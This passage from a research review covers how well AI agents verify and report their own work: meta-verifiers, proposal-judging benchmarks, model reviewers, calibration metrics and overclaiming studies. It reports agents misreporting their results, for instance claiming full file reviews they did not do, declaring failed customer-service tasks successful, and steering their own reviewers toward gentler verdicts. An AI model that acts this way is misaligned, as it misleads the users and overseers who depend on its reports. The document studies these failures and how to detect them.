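The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score for an invented reason. The team therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the flaws the verifier described were real and justified its score. Once this judgment counted towards the reward, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

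The team then trained the proof writer to assess its own work. It had to produce a proof and a self-assessment, and a response in the right format earned this reward:

*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × *m* × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|)

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the model gave itself, and *m* is the quality of the self-assessment. If the model writes a worthless proof and gives it a perfect score, its reward is 0. If it accurately explains why the proof is worthless, its reward is 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The reward is therefore higher for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and highest for fixing it.

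In one test, the model revised each proof until it gave the proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. Its proofs improved as the limit on attempts rose, and those it rated highest were better than average. This evidence is partly circular, because the team's own verifier graded the proofs.

Human experts graded the competition results. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. When the system failed to solve a problem, it could usually find real flaws in its attempt.

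Repeated checking works for flaws that the verifier detects at least occasionally. If each check has a 5% chance of catching a particular flaw, and the checks are independent, 64 checks will catch it about 96% of the time. But more checks won't help if the verifier never detects that kind of flaw.

The method also needs experts who grade consistently enough for a model to learn from their grades, but it can require less human work after that. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs by itself, and its labels matched expert judgment well in quality checks.

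### Judging research proposals

Experts agree much less about research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and counted how often each model chose the one an experienced researcher had preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores.

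To estimate how well a person would do, Baig and colleagues compared these labels with the scores of researchers who had rated the same proposals but hadn't discussed them with the labeller. The scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best score would have been about 60% on average.

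Fable 5 probably has some ability, though. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a separate test where it scored one proposal at a time. It also agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If Baig and colleagues calculated that figure the same way as the overall 60%, Fable 5 agreed on only about four of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing.

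In each of those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The models gave too much weight to how closely each proposal answered it, although the rubric in their instructions warned against this. When the researchers removed the question, agreement rose by 17 percentage points. A model's stated probability that one proposal was better also changed by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two.

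Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

### What the expert labels can establish

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, not whether a proposal would have led to useful research. Nobody carried out the proposals to find out. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points each time it correctly disagreed with them.

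The 77% also applies only to unusually clear choices. Before discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed on 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Matching their choices on typical pairs would therefore be little evidence that a model can judge the work well.

Baig and colleagues studied recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Experiments could eventually settle the disputes about facts, but not how much novelty should count.

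The gap between models and people is probably real, but its size is also uncertain. The researchers had discussed their scores with a partner, whereas the models judged alone. Using only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals raises the human figure to 83%, but leaves just 50 of the 92 pairs.

Outcomes could replace expert opinion if researchers could find a good way to measure them. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but the paper suggests that citation speed is a poor measure of research quality.

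Models do much better when they can learn from experiments as they go. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight fixed problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Sherburn measured how much compute each model needed to match the best human attempt on the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

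TasteVal and TASTE test different skills as well as different amounts of feedback, because a TasteVal model never has to decide which problem deserves attention. Models seem particularly weak at making that choice. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. In METR's November update, according to Newsroom America, models designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

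### Review by a second model

A second model that reviews finished work may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it, just as an agent that writes tests for another agent's code may. Adding more reviewers helps less if they also miss those errors.

If each reviewer misses 30% of faults and their misses are independent, three reviewers together miss only 2.7%. Suppose instead that the reviewers all miss the same 20% of faults, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest. A single reviewer still misses 30% of all faults, but three together miss about 20%. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would also miss almost all of the faults that the first three missed.

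Reviewers can also believe a misleading account of the work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience with this, mainly using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On fairly straightforward tasks, a separate reviewer described the work reasonably well if the researcher told it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. On very difficult tasks, agents sometimes wrote reports that convinced reviewers the agents had achieved something they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the researcher told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.

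Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. The researcher also found that review scores could misrepresent real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. A company that generates many attempts and keeps the one with the best review may therefore select the most misleading report.

These observations come from one person, who gives no counts, and the models are no longer the newest. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports a related problem with GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds the model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is especially concerning when companies use model judges to set training rewards.

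### Can agents replace human code reviewers?

Software teams usually have a colleague read each change before adopting it. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can now do this for most changes. He points out that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and that changes often wait more than a day to be reviewed.

Monperrus also argues that human review gives less protection than people assume. Earlier research at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and the purpose of the code, and rarely catch deep logic errors. Agents produce far more code to review, and people may approve a change because it looks right and passes the tests. Monperrus wants an independent agent to review routine changes and people to keep approving high-risk changes, new designs and code for which someone must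 be legally accountable.

His strongest argument is that human review is weak. An agent only has to review better than a hurried person to replace one. Code is also easier to review than a research proposal, because the reviewer can run the program and point to the line that fails. Someone else can then confirm the fault, which is easier than finding it. DeepSeek's meta-verifier relies on the same advantage.

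His view also has some anecdotal support. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, says that Theo Browne, an early tester, disliked the model but called it an excellent reviewer that finds problems other models miss.

Monperrus has less evidence that agents catch enough of the serious faults. He presents no new experiment. He cites the high share of SWE-bench tasks that agents solve, but SWE-bench measures how well agents repair code, and its tests sometimes accept bad repairs. He also cites studies in which agents found the same kinds of fault as people and wrote comments of similar quality. Neither result shows how many serious faults an agent would miss.

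Separately written tests are a form of review. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, these tests gave GPT-5.6 Sol about half the benefit of the grader's own tests on SWE-bench Verified but very little of it on SWE-bench Pro, so most of the faults on Pro that a better check could have helped to fix remained.

Monperrus accepts that models from the same family may overlook the same security problems when they write code and when they review it. He suggests requiring several agents to agree, preferably using different models. That should make them less likely to miss the same problems, but he doesn't measure by how much.

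He would also bring in a person whenever a change crosses a set risk threshold or the agents report that they are uncertain. A team can enforce the threshold without relying on the agents' judgment, for example by requiring a person to approve any change to the payment code. Reports of uncertainty help only if the agents are unsure about the changes they got wrong.

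## Do agents know whether they have succeeded?

On coding tasks, agents greatly overestimate how often they succeed, and they are nearly as confident when they fail as when they succeed. They judge their own success more accurately when they can check the result against something they can see, such as camera images of a robot's work or the clues in a research question. Developers with records of past outcomes can correct an agent's overall confidence fairly easily, but teaching it to recognise which attempts failed is harder.

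### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities of success match its actual success rates. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures, even if the probabilities are too high or too low on average.

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures, or the reverse. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed on four. Agent A gives every task a 40% chance of success, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which tasks succeeded. Agent B gives its four successes a 90% chance and its six failures 80%. Its average estimate is 84%, more than twice the true rate, but a user who accepts only the results rated 90% will get all four successes and no failures.

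Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts the estimates into groups, such as 70% to 80%, and averages the gap between confidence and success:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*s*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of estimates in group *k*, *N* is the total number, *s*ₖ is the group's success rate and *c*ₖ is its average estimate. Agent A's ECE is 0. Agent B's is 0.4 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.6 × |0 − 0.8| = 0.52.

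AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = *P*(*p*₊ > *p*₋) + ½ *P*(*p*₊ = *p*₋)

Here *p*₊ is the estimate for the success and *p*₋ the estimate for the failure. Agent A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Agent B scores a perfect 1.

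The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared distance between each estimate *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Agent A scores 0.24 and Agent B scores 0.39, where lower is better. B's estimates are too high overall, but correcting for this makes them far more useful.

### Three coding agents rate their own patches

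The most direct test of coding agents comes from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had three models attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Separate agents running the same model then estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the bug report and the original code. Others saw the finished patch, and some of these were told to look for bugs before estimating. All could read and search files but not run code.

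| Model (actual success) | Estimate | Average | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
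| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

After reading the finished patches, the agents expected success 2 to 3.5 times as often as it occurred. Faulty hidden tests may explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it for GPT-5.2-Codex, they would have had to reject 38 working patches out of 100.

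All nine Brier scores are also worse than the score from predicting the model's actual success rate for every patch, which would be 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. The agents didn't know those rates, but a company that had kept records would know them.

Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini each overrated both their own patches and the other's. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%.

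### Accepting every patch rated at least 70%

A company might use these estimates to decide which patches to adopt without human review, accepting every patch that the reviewing agent rates at least 70% likely to be right. Across the three models, 84 of the 300 patches were right and 216 were wrong. In the standard review, 72% of the estimates for wrong patches were 70% or higher, so the company would accept about 156 wrong patches. Even if it also accepted all 84 right ones, 65% of the patches it adopted would be wrong. With well-calibrated estimates, that share would be at most about 30%.

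Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cuts the share of failed patches above the threshold to 45%. The company would then accept about 97 failed patches, which would still be at least 54% of all the patches it accepted. Raising the threshold would help little with Gemini 3 Pro, because its estimates cluster near 100% for both successful and failed patches.

### When more information doesn't help

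In all three models, agents that had seen only the problem distinguished successes from failures slightly better than agents that had also seen the patch, but the difference could easily be chance. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. One task involved a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underlying the browser. After reading a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

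In the same study, agents also estimated the chance of success when a run was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Confidence usually fell during a run. Claude Opus 4.5's average went from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its success rate of 27%. But confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so a company that stopped runs when the agent became doubtful would also stop many that would have succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

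By the 75% mark, GPT-5.2-Codex resembled Agent A. Its ECE was 0.19, better than any of its results in the table, but its AUROC was only 0.53. Its average estimate had moved closer to its success rate, but its individual estimates were no better at predicting which runs would succeed.

### Lower confidence or better information

Asking the models to look for bugs improved calibration for all three, but cost $0.52 per patch compared with $0.23 for a standard review. It sometimes exposed a real fault. For example, a one-line patch to OpenLibrary, a book catalogue, was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results, but it failed. The standard reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out and gave it 25%.

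But the same prompt could improve calibration without helping the agent find any faults, because any overconfident agent becomes better calibrated if it lowers all its estimates. If the agent has learned something about the patches, its confidence should fall further on the bad ones than on the good ones.

GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by 11 percentage points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the agent had only become more pessimistic. Gemini's fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on bad patches suggest that Gemini and Claude found real faults, but the difference between good and bad patches is not statistically significant for either model.

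A company with past results can lower an agent's confidence without a new prompt. Platt scaling fits a curve to the agent's earlier estimates and their outcomes:

*q* = σ(*a* × *p* + *b*)

Here *p* is the agent's estimate, *q* is the corrected estimate, σ is the logistic function, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the outcomes. For GPT-5.2-Codex's standard reviews, this correction reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from asking the agent to look for bugs.

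If *a* is positive, the correction keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58. With discrimination that weak, most of the corrected estimates should be fairly close to 35%. The company would no longer adopt many bad patches at its 70% threshold, but it would adopt hardly any patches at all, and people would have to review the rest.

### Predicting success before starting

An agent that could predict its failures could turn down work it can't do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could predict their own success. Every model overestimated its success rate before attempting short Python tasks, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. Among the Claude models, but not the others, the more capable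 ones tended to do better on both measures.

The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. Solving a task earned $1, failing cost $1 and declining cost nothing. The expected profit from accepting a contract is:

*E* = *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1 = 2*p* − 1

A model that believes it has an 80% chance of success expects to earn 60 cents from a contract that pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure. But the researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve only half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that judged its own ability perfectly would accept only the contracts it could complete, earning an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

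Each model saw the result of every contract it accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. The models that improved mainly accepted fewer contracts and became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances, so the poor results came from overconfidence rather than a willingness to take risks.

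In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on SWE-bench Verified and restate their confidence after every tool call. Only four models' confidence ratings distinguished successes from failures significantly better after they submitted their work than after their first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the partial record and told it to consider signs of confusion.

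### When the bug is already fixed

Sometimes an agent is asked to fix a bug that somebody has already fixed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in this situation in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. Their benchmark, FixedBench, contains 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the developers' fix already applied. Agents could add tests or comments but should have left the rest of the code alone. The five models made needless changes on 35% to 65% of the tasks.

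The instructions had a large effect. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Failure to notice the repair explains only some of the needless changes. A model judge read Claude Sonnet 4.6's records and found that the agent acknowledged the existing fix in 79.5% of runs when told to reproduce and fix the bug, and in 81.0% when allowed to leave the code unchanged. But the agent left the code alone much more often when the instructions made clear that this was acceptable.

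Permission to do nothing did harm when the repair was wrong, because the agents more often left it in place. In 150 other tasks, the researchers applied a faulty patch from a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks when given only the bug report, and in 81.3% when also permitted to do nothing. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 77.3% and 93.6%, respectively.

These tasks are better evidence than the small AUROC differences on SWE-bench Pro that a plausible patch misleads agents. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.7% of the tasks with the faulty patch in place and 27.3% of the same tasks without it. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5.3% with the patch and 24.4% without it. A faulty patch can also make the bug harder to repair, but in most cases the agents didn't attempt a repair.

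### When the agent can see the result

Agents judged their work much better in *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where they controlled a simulated two-armed robot. The 25 tasks included stacking objects and passing them from one hand to the other. The agents could look through cameras and read the robot's sensors, but a hidden verifier checked whether they had succeeded. When an agent stopped, it could report success or failure. The main concern is a false success, in which the agent reports success but the task is not complete in the final state.

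| Agent | Successful attempts (of 75) | Correct success claims | False successes | Failures it reported | Failures without a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 55 | 54 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own software | 37 | 36 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 34 | 30 | 11 | 12 | 18 |

When GPT-6 Astra claimed success, it was right 95% of the time (54 of 57). Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time with either software. These rates are higher than the agents' success rates across all attempts, which were 73% for GPT-6 Astra and 49% and 45% for Claude Opus 5, so a claim of success was some evidence of success. Attempts without a claim had run into a limit on time or tool calls, so they don't show what the agent believed. The failures are also few, and they come from three attempts at each of the same 25 scenes.

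Research questions with short answers allow a similar check. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models search the web and state their confidence at every step. The AUROC for confidence at the final step averaged 0.85. It was about 0.89 on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, and about 0.79 on expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

BrowseComp questions contain several clues that the answer must fit. One question asks for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. An agent that finds a candidate can check it against each clue, which probably helps it recognise a wrong answer. An agent that misreads a bug report has no such list to check its patch against.

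Confidence earlier in the search was a poor predictor of whether the final answer would be correct. Halfway through, none of the measures Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60. Agents often switch leads, an average of 8.5 times per run on BrowseComp, and their confidence in an abandoned lead has little to do with the final answer. Li and colleagues therefore recommend waiting for the final answer and starting again if confidence in it is low. In their experiments, this worked better than intervening during the search.

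### Learning from past outcomes

Recalibration can use more than the agent's final estimate. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features of each run, mostly from the probabilities the language model had assigned to its own words, and fitted a simple statistical model to runs with known outcomes. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Discrimination improved more on simple factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.752.

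Developers can also reward a model for honest confidence during training. Ordinary training with verifiable rewards gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. A correct answer at 90% scores 0.99.

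One might worry that the model would deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence to avoid the penalty. But if an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, and it then equals:

*E*(*R*) = *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

This rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

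Damani and colleagues tested the method on a small open model. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50. Accuracy was almost the same. On mathematics problems, ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26.

These tests involved single answers, but in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) applied a similar reward to every step of an agent's work, scoring the agent's confidence at each step against the attempt's final outcome. On simulated household chores, a small model's ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare, since estimating the same low success rate at every step would also have given an ECE near zero.

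Discrimination in the first three steps also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which an agent must do to choose between several drafts. Such training did improve this ability in the early steps of a set of text-based games.

A model's internal activity may contain information about failure that isn't in its output. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three small coding models. The better of their two methods reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, depending on the model and type of task, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the probabilities the model assigned to its words. They didn't compare the method with the model's stated confidence, and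 it requires access to the model's internals.

### Why these methods need known outcomes

Recalibration, reward training and classifiers of internal states all require attempts already labelled as successes or failures. Mammen and colleagues chose coding tasks because tests can label attempts automatically. Zhang and colleagues describe labelled runs as expensive even for benchmark questions, because each one requires computing time, tool use and human evaluation.

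The memo on redesigning the invoicing system may never be labeled a success or a failure. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 outcomes. A company that commissioned ten such memos a year would need ten years to collect that many outcomes, plus the years each decision takes to play out, and by then it would be using a different model.

Expert grades are quicker to collect than outcomes, but a model trained on them learns to predict what experts will approve. In the TASTE study, experts initially agreed about research proposals only slightly more often than they would have by chance, so predicting one expert's verdict would reveal little about another's and even less about a proposal's eventual outcome.

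Developers could instead train confidence estimates on checkable tasks and hope that they carry over to other tasks. There is some evidence that they do. A calibrator that Zhang and colleagues trained on several benchmarks had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the methods they compared on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks it hadn't seen. When Damani and colleagues tested their question-answering model on unfamiliar subjects, its ECE was 0.21, which was lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training but seven times its ECE on familiar questions. Both tests used questions with known answers, and researchers can't measure whether confidence carries over to tasks without known outcomes.

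A company doesn't need data on past outcomes to ask an agent to look for faults, so it could do this with the memo today. The agent might find a wrong figure or a missing cost. But the company couldn't tell whether the agent's confidence had fallen too little, as it did in the bug-finding reviews, or too much, as Claude Opus 4.5's did late in its coding runs.

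## Why do agents report unfinished work as finished?

Agents often leave part of a long task undone and then report the whole task as complete. The most likely cause is training that rewards work for looking finished, although the evidence for this in current models is indirect. Limits on an agent's ability or on how much text it can handle may explain why it leaves work undone, but they don't explain well why it then says the task is complete.

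### Mistakes, false successes and overclaims

Suppose an agent reports that it fixed an invoicing program and that all the tests pass. If it ran the tests and they passed, but customers in Tokyo still get wrong invoices, the agent made an honest mistake. Its claim is also a false success, because the program's final state shows that the task isn't complete. If the agent never ran the tests, its report is an overclaim, even if the repair happens to work.

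The final state of the program or database is enough to identify a false success, and the record of the agent's actions is enough to identify an overclaim. Identifying an honest mistake requires both, because the result must be wrong and the record must contain the work the agent described, with no sign that anything was wrong. None of this evidence shows what the agent intended.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files and told it to go through each one, flag problems and fix what it could (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). The agent reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11.

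### File reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks, to measure how common such reports are (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). In two of the tasks, the agent reads documents, in one to plan a software team's next stretch of work and in the other to check a collection of mathematical proofs. The other three are a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The prompts ask the agent to say how it scoped its review.

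Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models used their makers' agent software, and the four open models used Claude Code.

A program measured how much of a task's files the agent had read by searching the output of the agent's tools for lines that occur in only one file. It counted a file as opened if at least one of that file's unique lines appeared. This threshold is lenient, since a keyword search that returned a single line could meet it. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). They read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs.

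Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each report against the list of files the agent had and hadn't opened. In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review. In 213 it didn't mention that the review was incomplete, and in 152 it admitted this. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading. The table shows the results for six of the models, each with 100 runs.

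| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Grok-4.6 left the reader with a false impression in 62 runs, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 5, though it would look the most honest of these models if only explicit claims counted.

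These rates don't describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### What the unread files contained

Each task contained one to four planted defects, and the researchers had recorded in advance which lines an agent would need to read to find each one. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

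Agents missed those defects mostly because they hadn't read all the evidence, not because they falsely claimed a full review. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed an even larger share of defects, 76.8%, but many of those runs were proof reviews, where the defects were harder to detect. Still, a false claim of a full review removes the reader's reason to check further, while a person who reads "I checked 30 of the 50 files" knows to look at the other 20.

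### Delegating the work to other agents

An agent can divide a large review among subagents, which are other agents that it starts and instructs. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 more runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

Delegation increased the number of runs that covered every file, but the remaining incomplete reviews were no more honest. Among the Claude models, a larger share of incomplete reviews was misleading than when the agent worked alone. Among the GPT models, the share stayed at or near 100% either way. The comparison is imperfect because delegation also changes which reviews end up incomplete.

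Some of these false reports may be honest mistakes by the main agent. A subagent might say it has read a folder when it hasn't, and the main agent might repeat this to the user. Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document published with the model describing its tests and risks) acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

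### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of a database. Its main data came from tau2-bench, where agents help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company.

Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed. The agent claimed success in 616 of the failures (36%) and admitted failure or handed the customer over in 753 (44%). The other 361 were unclear. Advani sorted the closing messages by searching for typical phrases, and the results matched human readers' judgments in 91.5% of a sample of 200. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all success claims were false.

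GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%, even though it reasons at length before it answers. In the runs Advani inspected, it reasoned that the action should have worked but didn't check whether it had.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by setting. It was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. This suggests that an outside check prevents many false claims, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because the telecom tasks differ in other ways and produced only 15 false successes.

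Advani also analysed AppWorld, a set of tasks using personal apps such as email and payments. The agent ends each task by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs, but those runs used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now far out of date. In the 2026 robot tests by Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra claimed success in only 3 of its 20 failures.

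### Detecting false successes

Model judges were poor at spotting the false successes in tau2-bench. Advani tried five judges with several prompts, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Giving judges the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to take confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. They included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models might do better.

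A simple statistical classifier, trained on word frequencies in labelled runs, scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Staff who reviewed the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. About half of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

The classifier detects wording typical of false successes but does not check the result. Its AUROC fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or vice versa. In a preliminary test, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed its classification in 20% to 25% of cases. It also needs examples with known outcomes, which are scarce for tasks that are hard to check.

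### Misreports in real coding sessions

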